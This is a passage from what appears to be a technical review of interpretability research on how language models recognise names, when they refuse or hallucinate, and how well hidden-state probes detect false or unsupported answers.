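The unknown-name feature also affects the recall process described by Geva and colleagues, in which attention heads extract an attribute from the subject's enriched hidden state and move it to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar process in Gemma 2. When the prompt named the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, for example, two heads in the smaller model promoted words such as "Raptors", "Clippers" and "NBA". These heads attended much more to a known name than to an unknown one.

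Boosting the unknown-name feature on a known name made the heads attend less to the name, and boosting the known-name feature on an unknown name made them attend more to it. To test whether boosting any feature would have the same effect, Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature with ten random ones. The known-name feature raised attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons in each Gemma model and in seven of ten in Llama. The unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than the random feature in nine of ten comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but in only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B did so in nine of ten.

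This may explain the knockout results of Saynova and colleagues, in which guesses depended less on the subject than recalled facts did. If a model doesn't recognise a name, the heads read less from it, and the rest of the prompt influences the answer more. No one has tested this link directly, since the two studies used different models and sorted their prompts differently.

### Attribution graphs

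A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active but doesn't show how one leads to another. An *attribution graph* is an attempt to draw these connections for a single prompt and a single output token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It works in five steps:

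1. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original units. These features read from one layer and can write to any later one.
2. They run the prompt and add "error nodes" for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. A contribution can be positive or negative.
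4. They remove the minor features and group the remaining ones by meaning, such as several features for Michael Jordan.
5. They return to the original model, strengthen or suppress a group, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters most, because the graph describes the replacement and is only a hypothesis about Claude itself.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

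Lindsey and colleagues compared the question of which sport Michael Jordan plays with the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers gave Claude only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, outside any chat, it produced "Pickleball". When a user asked the question in a chat, Claude responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of the person.

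The graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so declining appears to be the default. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" also activate "unknown name" features, which further promote "can't answer". Other features push Claude to name a sport, but they are too weak to prevent the apology.

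In the Jordan prompt, features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. Together these inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, which lets Claude reply "Basketball". The Jordan features and a general tendency to name a sport after the word "sport" both support that reply, so even this clear case of recall depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

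The table shows how Claude's first word changed when the researchers altered one group of features. The multipliers are relative to a reference level of activity. The figures come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

| Question about | Change | Most likely first words |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I", which starts a refusal (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at 5× | "Chess" (51%), "Tennis" (14%) |
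| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | "Chess" (39%) |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at 20× | "I" (54%), "Basketball" (34%) |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at 20× | "Basketball" (99%) |

Most rows fit the proposed circuit. The two interventions on the Batkin prompt are especially informative because they made Claude invent an answer instead of refusing, without giving it any information about Batkin. The last row doesn't fit. If "unknown name" features promote refusal, strengthening them should have made Claude less willing to answer about Jordan, but it did not. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change these features by much more than they normally vary, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

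### A familiar name and the wrong paper

The circuit can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Claude declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They inhibited the "can't answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. When the researchers raised them to 5×, Claude described Batson as the writer of several papers but gave no title. At 15×, it described Batson as an American author and invented a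 work called "The Batson Principle".

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude answered instead of declining because it recognised Karpathy's name, although it had no paper by him to recall. It would then have produced a plausible title from what it had learned about his field. If so, the answer looks like an associated hallucination, since a real association with the subject led to a false statement. The intervention supports this explanation of why Claude answered at all, but gives less evidence about why it chose that title.

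These are hand-picked cases. By Lindsey and colleagues' own estimate, attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even a successful graph captures a small fraction of what the model does. Three limits are particularly relevant to unfamiliar names:

- The replacement is less likely to have learned features for obscure people and things, so error nodes can dominate their graphs.
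- The graphs do not readily show why a feature is inactive. The researchers could find the inhibition of "can't answer" only by comparing two similar prompts.
- The method takes attention patterns as given, so it could not have revealed the effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what Claude has learned. The circuit may only use a name's familiarity as a plausible sign that Claude can answer the question. That sign will often be correct, because a model usually learns more about people and things that appear often in its training text. It is misleading when the text mentions a name frequently but the requested fact rarely.

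*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that the gap between recognising a name and knowing a specific fact about it grows with fame. Suppose a model needs about 100 mentions to learn a fact, and its training text mentions a bridge 10,000 times, names its river in 3,000 of those mentions and gives its opening year in 20. The model will recognise the bridge and know its river, but not its opening year.

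Suppose a model has learned which river a bridge crosses but not the year it opened, and is given the prompts "[Bridge name] crosses the river" and "[Bridge name] opened in the year". A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so at the end of the name, the known-name feature has the same value in both prompts. It therefore can't indicate that one fact is available and the other isn't. If the feature suppresses refusal in both cases, the model recalls the river and guesses a year. Features at later tokens can depend on the rest of the question, as Claude's "known answer" features could, but the Karpathy case shows that these can also activate wrongly.

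*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured recognition and correctness for the same athletes. The study tested four Polish Bielik models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters, on 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. A probe on each model's hidden states separated the famous athletes from the invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. A model counted as fully reliable on an athlete only if all five of its one-sentence descriptions of that person were correct.

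| Model | AUROC, famous or invented | Famous athletes always described correctly, strict marking | Same, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model recognised famous athletes almost perfectly but could rarely describe them without an error. It often identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some answers also failed strict marking only because the length limit had cut them off, so the lenient column is probably the fairer comparison. Even under lenient marking, the model recognised athletes far more often than it described them reliably.

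Part of the AUROC could come from the odd spelling of invented names. Brzezinka tested this with a simpler signal that needs no training, which measures how concentrated activity is among a layer's MLP units. This signal separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97, so spelling can't be the main explanation. It also separated obscure real athletes from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.82, although the models presumably knew almost nothing about either group. Some of what it detects must therefore come from the names themselves.

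*Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows that the hidden states of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, differ in content between familiar and unfamiliar names. The study subtracted the word scores for one prompt from those for another. The states for real inventors yielded words for related facts, such as alternating current for Tesla, while those for fictional inventors yielded only fragments of their names. Yet the model was about as confident about the height of the fictional Mount Silverhorn as about the height of the real Mount Cook.

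### Other languages and other models

A recognition signal might depend on the language of the question, particularly in a model trained mostly on English. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes on questions in Polish and tested them on the same questions in English, and vice versa. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC. This was a fairly easy test because the probes had already seen the same names in the other language. On new names, the Bielik probes still kept at least 98%, but those for two Gemma-4 models kept only 74% to 93%.

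The same study tested whether the signal grows with a person's or place's popularity on Polish Wikipedia. It clearly did in models with extra training on Polish text, where the average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 it was at most 0.11. Two of the Polish models could be compared before and after the extra training, and the correlation rose by about 0.17 in both. Familiarity thus seems to reflect the text a particular model was trained on more than how famous the subject is in general.

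Steering changed the refusal rate in both directions in Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the twelve models that refused questions without intervention. Moving the hidden state towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for questions about well-known people from 24% to 100%, and moving it towards "familiar" lowered the rate for unknown people from 73% to zero. This result is clearer than the one for the known-name feature in Gemma 2, but it also comes from a single model.

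The other models show that recognition does not automatically control refusal. The four Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, and refused only twice. Refusal rates also vary widely between models. On one set of questions, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recorded 62.9% for a Llama model and 1.7% for a Qwen model. A model may register that a name is unfamiliar but not have been trained to respond to that signal with "I don't know".

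Refusal may not be the default in most models either. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models from five families. They measured how much higher the best token for starting an answer scored than the best token for starting a refusal, and traced the difference to attention heads and MLPs. Components that favour answering built up a lead in the earlier layers, and those that favour declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse it. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the questions that had no supportable answer.

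Claude's circuit declines by default unless recognition overrides it, whereas these models tend to answer unless doubt stops them. The two findings need not conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues used questions with missing evidence or no definite answer, and these may contain familiar names. Claude's training may also differ. The default refusal has so far been found in only one model.

Steering can also transfer a model's mistakes from one prompt to another. In an informal experiment with Gemma 2 2B in Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Adding the features specific to that prompt to a prompt about an invented tower raised the probability of "Dubai" from 2.8% to 7.5%, although another token remained more likely. This result deserves little weight, because in the same experiment, removing the features specific to Michael Jordan from an English prompt harmed the answer about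 as much as removing an equal number of random features. But it is what we would expect if these features carry whatever the model associates with a name, true or false.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise at least 14% of the invented names, and Claude and Gemini also claimed to recognise some. The study looked only at the models' answers, so it can't show whether a misfire like the one in the Karpathy case caused these claims.

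## Do internal signals show that an answer is true, or only where it came from?

The signals researchers have found inside models mostly reflect where an answer came from. They help detect many of the false answers a model makes up about people it has barely encountered, because the model produces these answers differently from recalled facts. Far fewer false answers can be detected this way when they rest on a strong association with the subject. Some experiments find a weaker signal of correctness among confident answers, but it is unclear what it represents. Researchers can much more easily detect whether a model took an answer from the prompt or its weights, but an answer from the right source can still be false.

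### One association, two answers

Cheang and colleagues make the main case for this view, and they illustrate it with the association between Barack Obama and Chicago. Given "Barack Obama studied in the city of", a model can use this association to answer "Chicago", which they treat as correct. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it can use the same association to give the same answer, which is false. (Obama actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He taught law in Chicago, so "taught law in the city of" would be a better true case.)

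In both cases, the model uses Obama's name to find a city that it has learned to connect with him. The facts of his life make one answer true and the other false, but the model's computation may be nearly the same for both. A probe that detects this computation would flag neither answer. It would flag the answer "Portland" when the model is asked for the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, because the model has no strong association between her name and a city.

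Cheang and colleagues used four relations from Wikidata in their experiments: a person's father, mother, spouse and date of birth. They left out places because a correct answer could be a city, a state or a country, and citizenship because a model can often guess it from a name.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

The study needed a way to tell associated from unassociated hallucinations without knowing what the models had learned. Cheang and colleagues labelled each answer as follows:

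1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The name of the father of [subject] is" and took its most probable answer.
2. They compared the answer with Wikidata, and used a second language model as a judge when the two did not obviously match. Every correct answer counted as a "factual association".
3. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and recorded how the model's probabilities for the next token changed.
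4. They measured the same change for the correct answers and used its average as a threshold. A wrong answer above the threshold counted as an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer as an unassociated one.

Their measure of change was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original set of probabilities, Q is the set after blocking, and M is the average of the two, then:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

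KL(P‖M) = sum over tokens of P(token) × log[P(token) / M(token)]

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when blocking changes nothing and 1 when the two sets of probabilities do not overlap. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 90%, with all other tokens counted as one alternative. If blocking the name lowers "Chicago" to 10%, the divergence is 0.53. If it lowers "Chicago" only to 80%, the divergence is 0.01.

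| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

About 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated hallucinations, the kind that is hard to detect. The share was much higher for well-known subjects than for obscure ones. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and only 1% were associated ones. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated ones, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. People who mostly ask about famous subjects would therefore meet these errors more often than the overall figure suggests.

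### How the two kinds of error look inside the model

Correct answers and associated hallucinations were similar at each of the three stages of recall that Geva and colleagues described. The hidden states for the subject's name were about equally large for both, whereas those for unassociated hallucinations were up to 5% smaller in the middle layers. Attention then carried about as much information from the name to the end of the prompt for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but much less for unassociated hallucinations.

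The difference was clearest at the last token of the prompt. In the early layers, the hidden states for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means two states point in the same direction. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, presumably because each state now held information about a different person. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations, whose states had received less information from the name and kept more of what the prompts had in common.

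Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. They tested consistency separately by sampling five answers to each prompt. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
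| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Consistency of five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

A subject's page views, which are external to the model, detect unassociated hallucinations about as well as the answer's probability and almost as well as the probes. Much of what the probes detect could therefore be how well known the subject is. Page views and probability are useless for detecting associated hallucinations because these errors and the correct answers concern similarly famous people, and the model gives both with similar confidence.

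The last-token probe's 0.69 is still clearly better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72. So LLaMA's hidden states contain some information that separates associated hallucinations from correct answers, but too little for practical use. At one setting, the detector caught 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. At the same setting, the detector for unassociated hallucinations caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers.

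### Teaching a model to refuse

If a model's hidden states do not separate two kinds of answer, training it to treat them differently should be hard. Cheang and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to hallucinations while keeping its answers to 1,000 others it had got right. When trained to refuse prompts that had produced unassociated hallucinations, the model refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, compared with only 33% for associated hallucinations.

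The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 28% of the prompts that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so it was about as likely to withhold a true answer as an associated false one. This is consistent with it having learned to refuse when it had little stored about the subject, since both groups contain subjects it had learned about.

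### How much of the result comes from the labels?

These experiments risk being circular. Cheang and colleagues define an associated hallucination as an error that depends on attention to the subject, and then find that such errors depend on attention to the subject. They acknowledge this and point to two further interventions, one corrupting the hidden states of the subject's name and the other those of the last token. Both changed associated hallucinations about as much as correct answers, and unassociated hallucinations less.

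These checks are only partly independent of the labels. Corrupting the name's hidden state removes information that attention would otherwise carry to the end of the prompt, so an answer sensitive to one intervention will probably be sensitive to the other. The probe results are better evidence, because the labelling did not require the two groups to have similar last-token states.

The labels may also separate errors by the model's confidence. When the researcher blocks the subject, a name's probability can fall further if the model had made it very high than if the model had spread its probability over many names. Cheang and colleagues found that correct answers and associated hallucinations had more concentrated probabilities than unassociated hallucinations. If the threshold selects confident errors, that would help explain why the answer's probability doesn't reveal them.

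The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It is an average over correct answers, so some correct answers fall below it. A wrong answer just below it may depend on the subject as much as those correct answers do, but the study counts the wrong answer as unassociated and the correct ones as recall. Lucky guesses also count as recall. The choice of relations limits this problem, since few guesses at an exact date of birth will be right, but some names contain clues. An Icelandic patronymic, for example, usually gives the father's first name.

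Blocking attention to a name can't show whether an answer rests on a fact about the person or a pattern in the surname, so some answers labeled "associated" may rest on heuristics.

### Confident errors from a surname

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied such heuristics directly by creating a correlation and controlling its strength. They generated profiles of 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birth city, university and employer. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ; otherwise, the attribute was random. They trained small models on text about half of these people and kept the rest for testing.

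Some detectors worked well when ρ was zero. All of them got worse as ρ rose, including probes on hidden states, and most were of little use at 0.9. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, even though these people's names followed the same distribution as those of familiar people. Models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters all had this problem.

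These results extend the argument of Cheang and colleagues to a different kind of error. The models had learned nothing about the people in the test, so any answer based on a surname came from a heuristic. If the surname had usually predicted the answer during training, the heuristic produced the same high confidence as a recalled fact. An internal signal can therefore fail to show where an answer came from, as well as whether it is true.

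Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, using a simplified problem in which a model predicts whether a label is +1 or −1. In one region of possible inputs, the label follows a pattern 99% of the time. In the other, it is a coin toss. For inputs it has never seen, a model that generalises well will give an output close to the average label:

- In the patterned region, the average has a size of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.
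- In the random region, it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

A detector that flags outputs below a threshold can catch unseen cases in the random region. In the patterned region, it misses them at any threshold below 0.98. Wang and colleagues prove this for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks, so the result does not strictly apply to an ordinary language model. They also call every answer about an unseen case a hallucination, although 99% of the answers that follow the pattern would be true. The theorem is therefore more about whether confidence can show where an answer came from than whether it can show that the answer is false.

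They also looked for the same effect in larger models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody controls the correlations in ordinary training text, so they estimated them from Wikipedia:

overlap = articles that mention both the question's and the answer's entities / articles that mention either

As the overlap grew, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B rated their own answers more highly and repeated them more consistently over ten attempts. In the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector did worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance at the highest level. Overlap is a rough measure, because a true answer will often share many articles with the subject too. But the pattern suggests that the problem isn't limited to the two models that Cheang and colleagues tested.

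### Errors on facts the model can recall

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found in *HACK* that hidden-state probes were more useful against some confident errors. To find questions that a model could reliably answer, they sampled six answers to each question and kept the questions it got right all six times. They then put the same questions in other ordinary prompts, some of which asked the model to be accurate, and the models got 3% to 14% of them wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful.

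Simhi and colleagues tested whether the model still held the right answers by steering its hidden states towards those typical of correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had previously answered reliably, and 5% to 7% on questions it had never answered correctly. The difference supports their sorting of errors into these two kinds, although steering did not correct most errors of either kind.

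Between 9% and 43% of the models' errors on questions they otherwise answered reliably were made with high confidence, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of confidence. Methods that relied on confidence did well on errors in general but much worse on these. Linear probes did almost as well on these as on other errors, and improved when Simhi and colleagues added more high-confidence errors to their training data.

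This is evidence against the strongest reading of Cheang and colleagues' argument, that hidden states show only whether a model has learned about the subject. Here the model had learned the relevant fact in every case, yet a probe could still identify some of the errors. However, the probe may have detected whether the model retrieved the fact on that occasion. If "Arctic fox" came from a general association with Greenland and "polar bear" from a specific association between Greenland and its national animal, the two answers would still differ in origin.

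*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found another signal of error in finance questions that a model answered the same way eight times in a row. A probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single signal from the model's output. The probe's lead was largest when the model had picked out the right numbers but applied the wrong operation, and when it had got a plus or minus sign wrong. These results show that a probe can detect some errors that a model makes every time. But these are mistakes of calculation, so they provide little evidence about whether a probe can detect false facts that a model recalls with confidence.

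### Checking an answer after giving it

A detector may have more information once the model has written its answer. Brzezinka found that detectors applied to the finished answer predicted errors better on average than those applied only to the question. A hidden state at the end of the question can show how familiar the subject is to the model. Hidden states computed after the answer can also reflect whether the answer fits what the model has learned.

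In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of the answer's key words, then blocked attention from the question's key words to see what information the probes used. For some answers, this reversed the probe's prediction, which means the prediction had depended on the link between question and answer. These answers tended to concern popular subjects and were more often correct. For the others, the prediction stayed the same, even when the researchers removed the question altogether.

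The second group raises a doubt about what these probes detect. The answer "Portland" is neither true nor false without a question. If a probe gives the same result when the question is removed, it must be detecting something that tends to accompany errors, such as the kind of answer a model gives when it is guessing. Luo and colleagues found this pattern mostly with obscure subjects, where a guess is more likely. They improved detection by treating the two groups differently, but did not report separate results for associated hallucinations, so the improvement doesn't show that probes can detect them.

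*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) separates a model's assessment of a particular answer from its general ability to answer the question. The study trained one probe to predict whether the model would judge its answer correct, and another to predict how reliably it could answer over 20 attempts. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the hidden states, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. By itself, this is weak evidence that the two signals are separate, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually almost unrelated too.

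In a second, more informative test, the study predicted whether the model's second answer would be correct, using the model's reliability, its stated confidence, its judgement of its own answer and the answer's probability. Adding the first probe's output raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934. The gain is small, but it suggests that the hidden states hold some information about a specific answer that these measures don't capture.

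*Legible Failures* (2026) ruled out learned facts by putting the relevant facts in the prompt and changing them at every trial. It detected errors by looking for disagreement between what a probe read from the hidden states and the answer the model gave. Disagreement worked better than the probe's confidence alone, which was no better than the model's own confidence. A model can therefore represent the right answer and still give a wrong one, even without recalling anything from training.

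In all these cases, a detector needs something inside the model that conflicts with the false answer. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may also have learned that he was born in Honolulu, and a probe might be able to use that association. If the model had learned only the false birthplace, the probe would have no conflict to detect. *D-Score* (2026) reflects this limit by counting an unsupported claim as an internal hallucination only if an ideal probe, with access to everything the model computes, would give the claim a low probability of being true. Detecting other false claims may require an outside source.

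*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) suggests a different test for confident errors in which a strong association overrides another part of the question. The test is to check which words in the prompt the answer depends on, not only how uncertain the model is. For example, if the answer "Chicago" depended on "Obama" but barely changed when the prompt said "studied" instead of "born", that would be a reason to distrust it as a birthplace.

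### Did the answer come from the prompt or from memory?

Many systems give a model documents to answer from, and users need to know whether the model used them. An Air Canada customer, for instance, relied on a chatbot's description of a refund rule that did not exist, and a tribunal held the airline liable. Knowing that an answer came from the model's weights rather than the company's policy would be useful even without a test of whether the answer was true.

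Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to make this distinction. Earlier studies often gave a model a false statement and observed whether it repeated the statement or gave the answer it had learned. Such a test mixes the source of an answer with the way a model resolves a conflict. Brink and colleagues instead built a data set, AttriWiki, in which only one source should be available for each answer:

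1. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and chose up to three named people, places or things in each.
2. They asked the model about each name in three ways, without showing it the passage. If it produced the name even once, they counted the name as known.
3. For a known name, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to supply the name from memory.
4. For an unknown name, they left it in the passage and removed a different one, so that missing names would not give the source away.
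5. They added a cue such as "The [description] is called" and recorded the hidden states as the model completed it.

The probes were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two sources. F1 combines the share of a source's cases that the probe finds with the share of the probe's labels for that source that are correct. A perfect probe scores 1. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.95 to 0.96 using the last token of the name, and 0.92 to 0.93 using the first token of the answer. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. The wording therefore gives some information about the source, but much less than the hidden states do.

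The examples answered from memory used known names and those answered from the prompt used unknown ones, so a probe could have learned to detect familiarity instead of the answer's source. Brink and colleagues tested this with questions that the model could answer from memory. The probe classified 92% of answers as coming from memory when they added an irrelevant passage, and 87.1% as coming from the prompt when they added a passage that contained the answer. The facts were familiar in both tests, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference.

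The probes also worked on two other sets of questions without further training. On SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage and the researchers had removed facts the model already knew, the probes correctly attributed 92% to nearly 100% of answers to the prompt. On WebQuestions, which has no passages, they correctly attributed 96% to nearly 100% to memory. The answers in each set all come from the same source, so a probe could score well just by detecting whether there was a passage. The result with irrelevant passages is evidence against this explanation too.

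A harder test put the right answer into an unrelated passage as a decoy. Accuracy fell to 72% for the linear probe and to 54%, almost chance, for a small neural network that had done slightly better on AttriWiki. The neural network had apparently learned to detect repeated names. Performance also varied by subject. In a separate test where prompts contradicted what the models had learned, the linear probe for Mistral scored 0.84 on geography but only 0.37 on facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki hardly covers.

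Answers from the wrong source were more often false. When the passage was irrelevant and the model had to rely on memory, answers that the probe attributed to the passage had an error rate up to 70% higher than the others. When the answer was available only in the passage, answers attributed to memory had an error rate about 30% higher. But many answers from the right source were also false, because a model can misread a passage or recall a fact incorrectly.

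"Memory" here means anything the model supplies from its weights, including heuristics and guesses as well as recalled facts. For example, a model might infer "Astrid Lindgren" from a few clues in a passage about a Swedish children's author. The probe would attribute that answer to memory whether the model had recalled a specific fact or chosen the most famous candidate.

Medical summaries show a similar gap between tracing an answer and checking it. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a model's attention to link each sentence of a summary to its source passage. Without extra training, the method achieved an F1 of over 0.92 for radiology reports and 0.88 for conversations between doctors and patients. They also used the strength of that attention to detect sentences the source did not support, with an AUROC of 0.77 for a model with medical training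 and only 0.59 for Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model.

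## How well do detectors built on hidden states work?

Detectors that read hidden states usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than any single measure of a model's confidence. Their advantage shrinks when they are compared with a detector that combines everything visible in the question and the output, and on one task it almost disappeared. They also tend to fail on questions unlike those in their training data. In long answers, the best of them catch about 70% of invented names and dates while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones.

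### How a correctness probe works

A correctness probe estimates from a hidden state how likely an answer is to be right. Most such probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight and add up the results. If h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant, then:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the probability p is 0.69.

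Training on graded answers adjusts w and b to make the average loss as small as possible:

loss = −log p if the answer is right, −log(1 − p) if it is wrong

Training a probe doesn't change the language model's weights. The test questions should ideally cover new subjects with new answers, since a probe could otherwise memorise which names tend to go with errors. A probe on the last token of the question predicts whether the model will answer correctly, while a probe on the answer's tokens checks an existing answer.

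*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reviews the early work. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied how well models judge their own answers when asked directly. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) improved detection by reading the hidden states at the exact tokens of the answer, such as "Honolulu" in a sentence about Obama's birthplace. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined 11 models and a simpler detector that needs only the average hidden state for right answers and the average for wrong answers.

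### Do hidden states hold more than the output reveals?

A probe is only worth building if it detects something that a cheaper method would miss. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold facts that do not show in their output. They needed one measure that would apply to hidden states and output alike, so they defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, they form every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer, score both answers, and calculate:

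K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

K is the AUROC within a single question. The full definition averages K over every phrasing of the question, but the experiments used only one phrasing per question. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if a score based on its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

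One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by their probability got three pairs right, so K was 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was true and ranking the answers by the probability of "True" got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight.

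The main experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade them. The probe's training questions shared no subjects or answers with the test questions. In all three main models, the probe had a higher average K than the best output score for all four relations. The average gap was 40% in relative terms. It was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 48% for Mistral 7B, but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

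For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe could not have done this by using the answer's probability, which was close to zero.

The practical benefit was smaller. When the models generated the most probable next token at each step, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest overall probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one that the probe rated highest raised it to 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%. When the reference answer was always included among the candidates, the probe reached 32.0%, so part of the shortfall is due to the models rarely generating some correct answers that the probe would rate highest.

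The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three: the answer's probability, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True". They used each score separately and trained only the probe. A trained combination of output signals might have narrowed the gap, but a better probe might have widened it, and Gekhman and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound.

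### Tests against stronger baselines

Li and colleagues built such a combination and measured what hidden states add to it. Their baseline joins five kinds of information:

1. the answer itself, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question
2. its surface form, such as its length
3. its text
4. signals from generation, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples
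5. the text of the prompt

They trained a classifier on each kind, combined the five results with another classifier, and then gave that classifier a sixth input from a probe. The added value is:

gain = AUROC(baseline with hidden states) − AUROC(baseline alone)

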